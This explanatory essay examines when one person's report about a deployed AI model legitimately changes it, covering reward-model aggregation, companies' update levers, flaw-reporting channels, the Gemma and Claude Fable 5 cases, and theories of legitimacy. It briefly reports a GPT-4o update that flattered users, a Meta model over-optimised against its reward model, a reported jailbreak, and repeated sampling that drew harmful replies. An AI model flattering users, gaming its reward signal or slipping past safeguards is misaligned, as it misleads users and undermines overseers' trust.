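# When one person's report changes a deployed AI model: the legitimacy of individual influence

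## How one report can change a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that the public or paying customers already use, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Grok or Meta AI. Companies keep changing these models after release, mostly based on statistics about very large numbers of users. Occasionally, they change one because a single person complained. A doctor, journalist, senator or hobbyist shows that the model did something wrong, the complaint reaches someone who can act on it, and a week later the model answers millions of people differently. Few of those people know about the complaint, and nobody asked them about the change. Whether they have reason to accept it is a question of legitimacy, and the answer depends partly on how the complaint reached the company, which part of the system the company changed, and how easily it can reverse the change.

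A report here is a claim by an identifiable person or group that a model behaved wrongly, with or without evidence. Many reports come from red-teamers, who deliberately probe a model for flaws as employees, contractors or outsiders. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already brought harm, loss or a breach of policy. A model prone to inventing criminal accusations has a flaw, which leads to an incident when somebody reads an accusation it has invented about a living person. Because the definition of a flaw includes implicit policies, a person who reports one may be pointing to a breach of a rule the company already has or asking, in effect, for a new rule.

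### Why ordinary feedback buries a rare report

Most users who dislike an answer can report it only with the thumbs-down button, and few do. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 200 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations with Cider Chat, a coding assistant.

Ratings can then enter training through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. In an April 2025 update, one of the signals used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users.

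Signals of human preference usually come from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, set out the version that Meta built for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model gives each reply *y* in a conversation *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a person prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is then

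P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons in the data.

Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two replies to a question about medication. Reply *a* is warm and clear, and 999 people choose it. The thousandth, a pharmacist, chooses *b* because *a* names a dangerous dose. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, 0.999, which puts the score of *a* ln(999), or about 6.9, above that of *b*. The pharmacist's vote is the only thing in these data that stops the gap from growing further, but it cannot reverse the gap, so the next round of training makes *a* more likely.

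The formula takes no account of what the pharmacist might know. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it treats a well-founded dissent the same as an accidental click. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3% of the time. Training a separate reward model for each cluster of preferences raised agreement to 63.5% for the first group and 73.1% for the second. They attribute the imbalance to the majority's size, but each group had 20 raters, so the simulation is better evidence that conflicting preferences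 interfere with one another than that larger groups dominate.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) also finds that a single reward model favours dominant groups, and that a leading remedy, training for whichever group currently fares worst, performs poorly when that group is a minority. A lone complainant is a smaller minority than any these methods are designed to find.

Many conversations never reach training. Meta's pipeline first removes those that fail privacy and safety checks, then prunes prompts that closely resemble one another, then samples from the remainder so that the mix matches real traffic or a chosen target. Pruning helps unusual conversations slightly because it reduces the near-copies of common ones, but the safety filter may well discard the exchange that upset someone. Nie and colleagues also experimented with predicting when a user would write explicit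 feedback, the signal closest to a report, but the only user signals they used to select training data were whether the user kept chatting and whether the user gave a thumbs-up.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call this kind of feedback a single lever, since participants typically just rank pairs of outputs. A report can convey reasons, which a ranking can't, but only if it goes through an escalation channel, meaning any formal or informal route that takes it to people who can change the model instead of into the pool. Bypassing the pool also removes a safeguard, because the pooling that leaves the pharmacist with little influence also stops a crank or a competitor from rewriting the model for everyone else.

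### What a company can change, and how fast

Users interact with more than the trained model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that companies can also change the instructions, filters and routing around the model without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A company's options differ in speed, in how many people they affect and in how easily the company can reverse them.

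| Means | Usual speed | Reach | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Every conversation in the products that carry the prompt | Easy: restore the old text |
| Output filter | Days to weeks | Only the requests or replies that it flags | Easy to switch off, slower to tune |
| Withdrawal of access | Hours, once somebody decides | Everyone who uses the withdrawn product, for any purpose | Technically simple, but may need outside consent |
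| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Everything the last update changed, improvements included | Moderate: repair the update and release it again |
| Written policy | Days to months | Usually all of a company's models, later ones too | Easy on paper, slower in the products |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | The model's behaviour generally, including parts nobody meant to touch | Hard: another training run, or a rollback |

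A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Editing it is quick because the edit is only a few sentences of text. xAI has steered its chatbot Grok this way, and OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is less selective than a prompt edit because OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update, so restoring the old version removes the good adjustments along with the bad.

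A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks requests or replies and blocks or diverts some of them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with hidden safeguards of this kind, which limited its use for AI research. Researchers and developers objected publicly. Anthropic kept the safeguards but promised to make them visible, a retreat that Goldman (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. A change to a filter can be so narrow that most users would not notice it, because they never trigger the filter.

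Withdrawal, at the other extreme, can be faster than any other means because it requires no engineering. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, the order arrived at 5:21 in the evening, Eastern time, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's citizenship in real time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who ran a script to record when the model went offline, lost access at 9:59, less than five hours after the order. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new guardrails, and the model returned on 1 July. Switching a model back on may be easy for engineers,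 but Anthropic first needed the government's agreement.

Google chose a smaller withdrawal in October 2025 with Gemma, a family of models for developers. It removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anybody could type questions to it, but kept it available to developers through the programming interface, according to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio after senator accuses model*.

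Written policy has the widest reach because it covers a provider's whole service. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and found none that ties its content policy to a particular version of a model. A new rule affects answers only once someone builds it into a prompt, a filter or the training signals, but it then applies to future models too. In November 2026, the Polish technology site Chip.pl described a package of such rules for ChatGPT in *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce*: refusals to detail the weapons and damage in mass attacks, temporary blocks on accounts that keep returning to the subject of violence, and messages to the parents of teenagers whose accounts OpenAI blocks.

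Retraining follows the company's release calendar. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. For urgent safety and style fixes, though, Nie and colleagues use a faster method, a small amount of direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model on pairs of better and worse replies. Training also has side effects that a prompt edit lacks. Meta's twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic as scored by the reward model, far above the usual range, but the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

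A company that wants a quick, reversible change while it investigates will therefore change the prompt, add a filter, withdraw the model or roll it back. It sets lasting rules through policy and retraining, which take longer and so leave time to hear from people other than the one who complained.

### Formal channels

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The systems include forms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, security bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and public registers such as the AI Incident Database. Three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields at OpenAI's bug-bounty page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Many of the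 flaw researchers they spoke to did not know these systems existed, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The forms often omit information that recipients need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they must know the model, the version, the country and how the user reached the model, because the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. Only two collect information about whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, though recipients said they need to know this because it affects which reports they handle first. Publicity can therefore raise a report's priority even within the formal system.

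A larger gap is in the kinds of problems people can report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors built these programmes for security holes. Policies that address conventional security breaches accept reports of them 91% of the time. The figure is 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact. Yet Piao and colleagues also found that most public incidents concern content. A person slandered by a chatbot may find the proper form, only to learn that the company does not count the slander as a reportable flaw.

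Longpre and colleagues built a form of their own, also called FLARE-AI, which accepts every kind of flaw, requires six fields and can address one report to several developers and registers at once. It is one of several proposals for coordinating disclosure across companies. It was still a demonstration when they released it on 1 July 2026, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations.

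### Informal routes

Longpre's talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* describes how people who find a flaw usually tell nobody, email one company, or post on social media to be the first to publicize it. An email may never surface again, as Longpre put it in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), while a post amounts to public shaming, and neither ensures a fix.

Still, informal routes have produced some of the fastest changes on record. People objected publicly to Fable 5's hidden limits, and Anthropic apologized through a magazine. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes the company telling WIRED that it had made the wrong tradeoff. Unlike a web form, a press inquiry gives the company a deadline, because the article will appear with or without a reply.

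A letter from a lawyer or legislator puts the company on notice, so that carrying on as before becomes a legal or political risk. In a letter to Google's chief executive published on 31 October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn said that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). By the standards that Piao and colleagues found, a report of a fabricated accusation would have been unlikely to succeed in most vendors' reporting programmes.

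Personal contact leaves the least trace, since a form produces a record that others can examine afterwards and a phone call may not. The order against Fable 5 came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, to the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes calls from Amazon and at least five other companies to administration officials on a Thursday night and a Friday morning. The model was off by Friday night. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models already offered the capability in question.

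### How firmly a change can be tied to a report

When a model changes after a complaint, the complaint may not be the cause. Evidence that it was comes in three grades: the company says so, outsiders reconstruct the change by testing the model, or only the timing suggests a link.

A company's own statement is the strongest evidence of why it changed a model, since nobody else knows its reasons. Anthropic's explanation of the hidden safeguards, which Willison reproduces, is unusually detailed. The company wrote that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they must be robust. It said it had chosen invisible ones to ship quickly, and that this was the wrong choice. From then on, flagged requests would pass openly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Even here, Anthropic admitted an error without saying which complaint had persuaded it. Companies also choose what to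 explain. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine providers keep public release notes, but fewer than half document changes in how existing models behave.

If a company doesn't disclose whether it changed a model, outsiders can test for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method in which a tester requests a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a model every hour, records the probabilities the model assigned to the candidate tokens, and looks for a sudden shift. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. When the researchers asked, two of the providers replied that they could not share details. This kind of test can show when a model changed but not why. To tie the change to a report, a tester would need to run the report's own prompts before and after the change, along with similar prompts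 for comparison. If only the reported behaviour changed, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Contracts can hinder such testing, since six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

A change that follows a report is weak evidence that the report caused it, and the evidence is weaker the more often the model changes anyway. Meta released eight new versions in nine months, so a complaint sent on a random day had roughly a one-in-five chance of being followed by a new version within a week, whatever its content. Chip.pl, for example, infers a link between ChatGPT's November 2026 rules and a report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when teenagers discussed self-harm, depression or eating disorders. The new rules do include notices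 to parents, but they deal with violence, and Chip.pl also mentions pressure from regulators and the press.

The Gemma case is a closer match in timing and subject. Even so, Google emphasized that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, and Whitwam writes only that the removal "appears to be tied" to the letter. The senator was not satisfied with Google's answer, and Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) announced a second letter three weeks later. Yet the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), states as fact that Google acted in response to the complaint. Records like this present a likely cause as an established one, so anyone who counts cases from them will overstate how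 often complaints succeed.

Different claims about one case can also fall into different grades. It is undisputed that Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a government order, but the claim that Amazon's report led to the order rests on Axios's unnamed sources. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access and wider cybersecurity worries alongside the warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The terms of the model's return give the link some support, since the government lifted its controls after Anthropic had dealt with the risk that Amazon's researchers identified. They do not show whether Amazon's report would have been enough without the other companies' calls.

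## What makes influence over a shared model legitimate

A reporter can cause a change without deciding on it. Amazon could warn the US government about Fable 5, but only the government could issue the order, and only Anthropic could switch the model off. Amazon had influence, which is the ability to affect someone else's decision. Authority is the recognised power to make that decision. A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it as properly made, even if they disagree with it. A company may have undisputed legal authority over its model and still change it in a way that gives users no such reason.

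Influence comes in degrees. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), compares people's influence by asking how much the news that each of them wants a decision raises the probability that an official will take it. Applied to a deployed model, the influence of a reporter *s* is

I(*s*) = P(change | *s* asks for it) − P(change | *s* does not ask).

This value is close to zero for most users. It would be 1 if a company made every change one reporter asked for and would have made none of them otherwise. That reporter would then have authority in practice, though not formally.

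### Three powers a reporter might hold

If a reporter has a right to be heard, the company must read the report, consider its reasons and reply. If the reporter has the power to trigger a temporary measure, the company must make a quick, reversible change while it investigates. A reporter with the power to settle the lasting rule would decide what the model does by default for everyone until the rule is changed.

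The reasons for reading a report do not by themselves justify changing the model. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The company should read the report, because the pharmacist may know something it does not and reading the report does not burden other users. It should also read a report from a stranger who is probably mistaken, since it cannot tell whether the report is sound without reading it. Changing the model, even for a day, requires more justification because it does burden other users. For example, a filter that blocks questions about doses also blocks a parent whose child has a fever. To justify that burden, the company needs evidence that serious harm is likely to occur before it can finish checking the report.

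A good case for the filter also doesn't show that the pharmacist should decide what replaces it. Uncertainty and urgency justified the filter, but once the company has checked the dose, it knows whether the report was right and has had time to hear from other people. The pharmacist can establish that the dose is wrong, but whether the model should then correct the figure, attach a warning or refuse all questions about doses depends on what patients, carers and doctors stand to gain and lose. Knowing more than they do doesn't give the pharmacist authority over them, which is the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts.

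Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, allows that unaccountable power is sometimes the only way to achieve an end important enough to override the objections to that power, as with emergency powers against a grave and urgent threat. He adds that such emergencies should be rare and that, outside them, the powerful should resolve the objections instead of overriding them. This argument supports temporary measures but not lasting rules made the same way. The two are hard to keep apart in practice, because somebody has to decide when the emergency is over, and whoever sets the terms for ending a temporary measure can use them to shape the lasting rule. Fable 5, for instance, came back only with new guardrails.

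### Input, process and output

In 1970 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf divided democratic legitimacy into input, which is participation by the people, and output, which is effective policy for the people. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) adds throughput, the process between the two, and judges it by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. For a change to a model, input concerns who had a say, and output concerns whether the changed model works better for the people it affects. Throughput concerns whether the company checked the report, followed its own procedure, recorded its reasons and asked anyone who might object.

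OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did fairly well on input legitimacy and badly on output legitimacy. Users' ratings fed its training, so far more people had some part in it than in any change that follows a complaint. Their input still counted for less than it might seem, because a person who clicks on a pleasing reply is rating that reply, not voting for a model that flatters everyone. Users had no vote on the rollback either, but it improved the output by removing the flattery.

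Schmidt argues that good results (output) can make up for limited public participation (input), and the reverse. A careful process will not reconcile the public to a bad policy or to having almost no say, but an incompetent, corrupt or biased one discredits a policy however many people took part and however well it works. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, therefore calls good process indispensable but no substitute for the other two. A single report is almost by definition limited input, so the legitimacy of acting on it depends on the fix working. If the report came in a private phone call that nobody recorded, users have grounds to doubt even a fix that works, because they cannot tell whether the company acted on the evidence or on the caller's importance.

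Schmidt was writing about the European Union, which holds elections. AI companies do not, so nearly all their decisions have little input, and it would be odd to condemn a change only because one outsider prompted it. She counts outside pressure, such as letters and protests, as input, but treats consultation that officials build into their own procedures as part of process. The usual worry about such consultation is that business groups get more access than unions or public-interest groups. A red-teamer who emails a company supplies input. If the company then puts that person on a standing advisory panel, that is consultation, and it matters who else is on the panel.

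Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, apply input and output legitimacy to language models. They set six criteria for an alignment target, the body of data that training turns into an objective for the model. The target should be:

- fine-grained enough to guide particular answers;
- generalizable to new situations;
- scalable, so that its values get wiser as more people take part;
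- robust, so that a resourceful third party would find it hard to influence;
- auditable, so that people can trace how it came about and how it shaped an answer;
- legitimate, so that the people whom the model affects recognise and endorse its values.

They rate current reinforcement learning from human feedback as low on legitimacy because a small group of paid contractors makes the comparisons, following instructions from an even smaller group of employees.

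The target is not robust if one well-connected person can rewrite it. But if no outsider could change it, the pharmacist's dangerous dose would stay in place. Robustness therefore makes sense as a criterion only if it means that evidence can change the target but money, threats and fame cannot. Klingefjord and colleagues tested part of this, looking at persuasion and factional slogans, and left hackers and other malicious actors for later work.

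In their own method, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to in a hard choice, such as how to advise a girl considering an abortion. It writes up what matters to each person as a card. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for that situation, and these judgments link the cards into a graph, where the values judged wisest rank highest. In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled those women experts in advance.

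That result is encouraging for anyone who wants rare knowledge to shape a lasting rule, because the women's values rose through other people's agreement rather than through access to a company. It is weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the trial measured how participants felt, and people who have just talked at length with an attentive interviewer may approve of a result that outsiders would have good reason to reject. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph for future work, so the trial could not test whether anyone would be satisfied with the resulting behaviour.

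### The argument from equality

All this assumes that people under a rule should have some say in it. An argument from equality explains why, and why one person's influence can be a problem even when that person is right:

1. The defaults of a widely used model act as shared rules.
2. People who live under shared rules have a claim to equal opportunity to influence them.
3. An escalation channel gives a few people more opportunity than everyone else.
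4. So influence through an escalation channel needs a special justification.

The conclusion is modest, since it asks for a justification without denying that one exists. All three premises are open to dispute.

### Are a product's defaults rules?

A company might reply that its model is a private product. If a restaurant drops a dish because one critic hated it, the other diners aren't entitled to a vote, and they can eat elsewhere. Lazar accepts the principle behind this reply. He writes that where a person properly has sole authority over some domain, the questions of who may decide and how are trivial, because that person may decide however she likes.

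But he denies that AI companies are in this position. He defines governing as deciding, implementing and, where needed, enforcing the norms that make an institution or community what it is. Lazar thinks the real target of alignment is the user, though people usually describe it as a way of controlling models. For instance, training and filters take away a user's option of getting instructions for a bomb. He calls this pre-emptive governance. People can disobey a law, and it must be public for them to follow it, but a model's refusal works even on people who have never heard of the rule, and they cannot disobey it unless they find a jailbreak. Lazar concludes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT govern their users, and that good results alone cannot justify this power. There must also be a justification for how the company uses it and for why that company is entitled to hold it.

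Lazar's example of a body that fails on entitlement is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the platform's decisions about content. He thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedure is impeccable, but that it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally and the community subject to its rulings never authorised it. If that is right, a company cannot make a reporter's preferred rule legitimate just by adopting it, since the company's own authority is in doubt.

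Lazar argues that people will not give up these systems, because the benefits are too great, but they may still leave one for another. A person who dislikes one chatbot's refusals can try a different one, though another company will have chosen its defaults in much the same way. Leaving is also much harder for some people than for others. A developer may be able to swap models in an afternoon, while an employee whose hospital has installed one cannot. Someone whom a model falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it at all.

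The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers a way to take these differences into account. In *The Pecking Order*, reviewed by Sharp (2023) in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, he argues that people have a basic claim not to stand beneath others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. He holds that a disparity of power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is narrow in content or context, or when people can avoid it without losing anything. On this approach, the less people lose by leaving, the more the option to leave weakens the complaint against a company.

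Lazar built his account mainly for systems that stand between people, such as social networks and search engines. He includes generative models partly because they increasingly write and summarise what people send one another. His account fits a private chat about dinner less well. The premise that defaults act as rules therefore holds only for defaults that decide what information or help large numbers of people can get, where leaving is hard. It does not hold for the layout of a recipe, which the company can decide for itself. Flattery is a harder case because it looks like a matter of tone, but Lazar counts shaping people's beliefs and desires as a form of power.

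### Equal opportunity to influence the rules

Dworkin rejects equal influence as an ideal and distinguishes it from equal impact. Impact is the difference a person can make alone, by voting for one decision over another. Influence also includes the difference a person makes by leading others to believe, vote or choose the same way. Equal impact isn't enough, because a government could censor one citizen and still count everyone's vote equally. Users who rate ChatGPT's replies have something like equal impact, since one click counts about as much as another, but this gives each of them almost no power over the model.

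Dworkin argues that equal influence is the wrong thing to ask for. Many people object to the political influence of a Rockefeller, whether because of its size or its source. Dworkin separates these two objections by imagining a society that has distributed wealth fairly. Some people there still have more influence than others because they studied harder, spent more of their equal share on campaigns, or lived in ways that made others trust them. Anyone who objects to the size of a Rockefeller's influence must object to theirs too, and Dworkin sees no reason to. He thinks citizens who took care never to have too much influence would be focusing on their share of power when they should be focusing on whether the decision is right. By this reasoning, a red-teamer who spends three hundred hours probing a model does not wrong a casual user by influencing it more, but an investor who gets a default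 changed by calling the chief executive may wrong that user.

Dworkin also distinguishes decisions by whether the right answer depends on what people want. A city choosing between a baseball stadium and an ice rink should find out how many people would use each. Whether capital punishment is right does not depend on how many people approve of it. The right length for a chatbot's usual replies does depend on what people want, so a single complaint that they are too long should count as one preference among millions. But if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose, one sound report is enough to show that the answer is wrong, however many users liked it.

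Kolodny, by contrast, thinks that unequal opportunity for influence matters in itself. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics, he considers frameworks that deeply affect people's lives and that change only when human attitudes and actions change. If some people have more opportunity than others to influence such a framework, he writes, they have more power over others, which they exercise through the framework. The natural remedy is to give people equal influence over it. Kolodny is not discussing AI, but a model's defaults fit his description wherever Lazar is right that they govern.

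Dworkin and Kolodny disagree less than they first appear to, because Kolodny asks for equal opportunity for influence, and the red-teamer's three hundred hours are compatible with that if the company would also have read other people's reports. They do disagree about cases like a researcher whose emails get a quick answer because the staff have learned to trust her. Dworkin doesn't object to influence that comes from earned trust. Kolodny thinks a stranger who has the same evidence but doesn't get a quick answer has a complaint. He allows that the complaint can be weaker if there are impersonal reasons for the unequal arrangement and those in charge have no more discretion than those reasons justify. A record of accurate reports is an impersonal reason to open the researcher's email first, but it doesn't justify letting her choose the rule.

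Sharp doubts that equal influence matters much by itself, since a bondsman who joins a million others in electing their next master is still a bondsman. He grants that Kolodny also requires regular elections and limits on officials' discretion. Users with equal votes on a company's defaults would be little better off than the bondsmen if the company could ignore the result. Republican philosophers would go further. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares Kolodny's concern about having another person as one's superior with the republican concern about domination, which Kolodny describes as exposure to someone's power to interfere with one's choices. If domination is the main problem, giving every reporter equal access does not solve it, because the company can still change the model as it likes.

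The argument from equality can rest on a weaker ideal than equal influence. *Power and Equality*, which treats political power as the opportunity to influence political decisions, describes an ideal of equal status that permits unequal power if the social justification for it is compatible with people's basic moral equality. This ideal is enough to support the conclusion, because it allows someone more influence for having better evidence but not for having a more important job title.

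### Persuasion and access

A defender of individual reports could deny that a good report gives its author any power. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) describe the common thought that people who influence others only by rational persuasion leave them free to make up their own minds, and so respect their autonomy and do nothing wrong. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats giving people reasons as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. Kolodny likewise allows elected representatives to sway the public by rational argument, but not by deception or manipulation. On this view, a pharmacist who shows a company the correct dose has only told it the truth.

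That is a fair defence of the pharmacist, but it does less for the company. Persuasion respects the autonomy of the people who hear the reasons, and the users who get different answers next week heard none. Persuasion also requires someone to listen, and another pharmacist may have sent the same table a month earlier to an address that nobody reads. The opportunity to persuade becomes unequal when somebody at the company decides which messages to open. Developers described that decision when they told Longpre and colleagues that publicity affects the order in which they handle reports. A reporter can also persuade with only true statements while omitting contrary evidence, which a company that listens to one person would find it hard to notice.

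Kolodny also denies that it is democratic for representatives to pursue a policy after they have plainly failed to persuade the public by argument. A similar test works for reports. If the evidence fails to convince a company's staff, and the person who sent the report then gets the change by threatening a hostile article, the staff were pressured rather than persuaded. They may have been wrong to resist, but that person's influence then has to be justified on grounds other than persuasion.

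Even so, it matters whose opportunities one compares. Dworkin compares political power horizontally, between private citizens, and vertically, between citizens and officials. An escalation channel gives the pharmacist more say than other users, which widens the horizontal gap, but it narrows the vertical gap, because without the report a few employees and contractors would have settled the matter among themselves. If a company closed its channels for the sake of equality, its users would be equal only in the way Dworkin says the citizens of a dictatorship are equal, in that none of them would have any power. Equality is therefore a reason for companies to open their channels to more people and to limit what any one person can obtain through them.

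### A nurse and a senator

Suppose an unknown nurse and a senator each send a company the same report, word for word. They write that the company's chatbot told a patient with kidney failure that an ordinary dose of a painkiller was safe. They include the model's name, the date, the full conversation and the page of a prescribing guide that contradicts the answer. They ask the company to correct the error and to stop the model from discussing doses at all.

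The company can run the same prompts again, and if the error recurs, the evidence is equally good whoever sent it. Suppose the company would correct the dose within a week with probability 0.9 if the senator wrote, 0.1 if the nurse wrote and 0.05 if nobody did. Measured as the increase in probability over no report, the senator's influence is 0.85 and the nurse's is 0.05, and nothing in the reports explains the difference. This company fails the requirement of consistency, which Lazar lists with authorship, transparency, accountability and resistibility among the constraints that make governing power procedurally legitimate.

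Some parts of the response should therefore be the same for both reports. Someone should read each report, rate the danger in the same way, apply the same threshold for a temporary measure, and tell the sender what the company decided and why. A company could make this more likely by hiding the sender's name from the staff who rate the danger.

Other parts may differ, though not necessarily in the senator's favour. If the error does not recur, the company has to rely more on the sender's word, and a nurse who watched the patient read the answer is a better witness than a senator who heard about it from a constituent. The chief executive may write to the senator and a safety engineer to the nurse, as long as both letters give the same explanation. If the senator is writing on behalf of a committee with legal powers of inquiry, the company may have to answer questions that it could decline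 to answer for the nurse, but those powers do not entitle a member of the committee to choose the model's defaults.

It is less clear whether a company should act faster for a senator than for a nurse. A senator's letter is likely to reach the newspapers, and if the flaw were a jailbreak instead of a wrong dose, people who wanted to misuse it would learn it from the coverage. The company would then have good reason to act faster for the senator. It would have the same reason if the nurse's account had spread on social media, so the risk of misuse justifies the haste, regardless of the senator's rank. Fear of hearings or new regulation may well explain why a company hurries, as it might after Senator Blackburn's letter about Gemma, but it gives a patient on another continent no reason to accept the result.

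The senator might claim to speak for millions of voters, whereas nobody elected the nurse. If the senator had asked constituents what they wanted from the model, their answers could help inform a lasting rule, but many of the model's users live elsewhere and had no part in the election. The senator therefore has no more right than the nurse to decide on the requested ban on all discussion of doses. The company could block such questions for a few days while it looks for similar errors. Before making the ban permanent, it would need to hear from people whom neither the senator nor the nurse represents, including patients who manage their own medicines, carers who cannot reach a pharmacist at night, and other nurses who use the model to check a calculation.

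## When severity justifies acting on one report

To hold the nurse and the senator to the same threshold for a temporary measure, the company has to set it before either of them writes. The threshold should depend on how bad the harm would be if the report is right, how likely the report is to be right, and how much a restriction would burden everyone else.

### What severity measures

The severity of a failure is how bad the harm is when it happens. It depends on how much each victim loses, whether they can recover, and how many people one occurrence can hurt. A chatbot that misstates a dose may kill one patient, while one that explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen could help a single user kill thousands.

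Severity is separate from frequency, which is how often the failure happens. The reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built has separate fields for severity and prevalence. Its sample report, on a method for extracting part of a model's weights, rates the severity as high and the prevalence as uncommon. They split severity into individual and societal scores after researchers told them that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor for one person and still be severe at scale. Because societal severity partly reflects how often a failure happens, a company that multiplies it by frequency may count frequency twice.

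Outrage can be a poor guide to how much harm a failure does. Severe failures often cause outrage, as Grok's edited images of women and children did, but a screenshot of a chatbot swearing at a user attracts more attention than one of a slightly wrong insulin dose. A company that ranks reports by how angry people are may well fix the swearing first. OpenAI (2026) separated outrage from harm when it announced its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of safety problems but excludes jailbreaks that merely make the model use rude language.

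### What one case proves

A single reproducible case proves that a model can fail in a certain way. It does not prove that the model often does.

A model that can produce a harmful reply may do so only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. A persistent reporter could therefore get a screenshot of a harmful reply to nearly three-quarters of these requests, even though most users who tried one would get a refusal.

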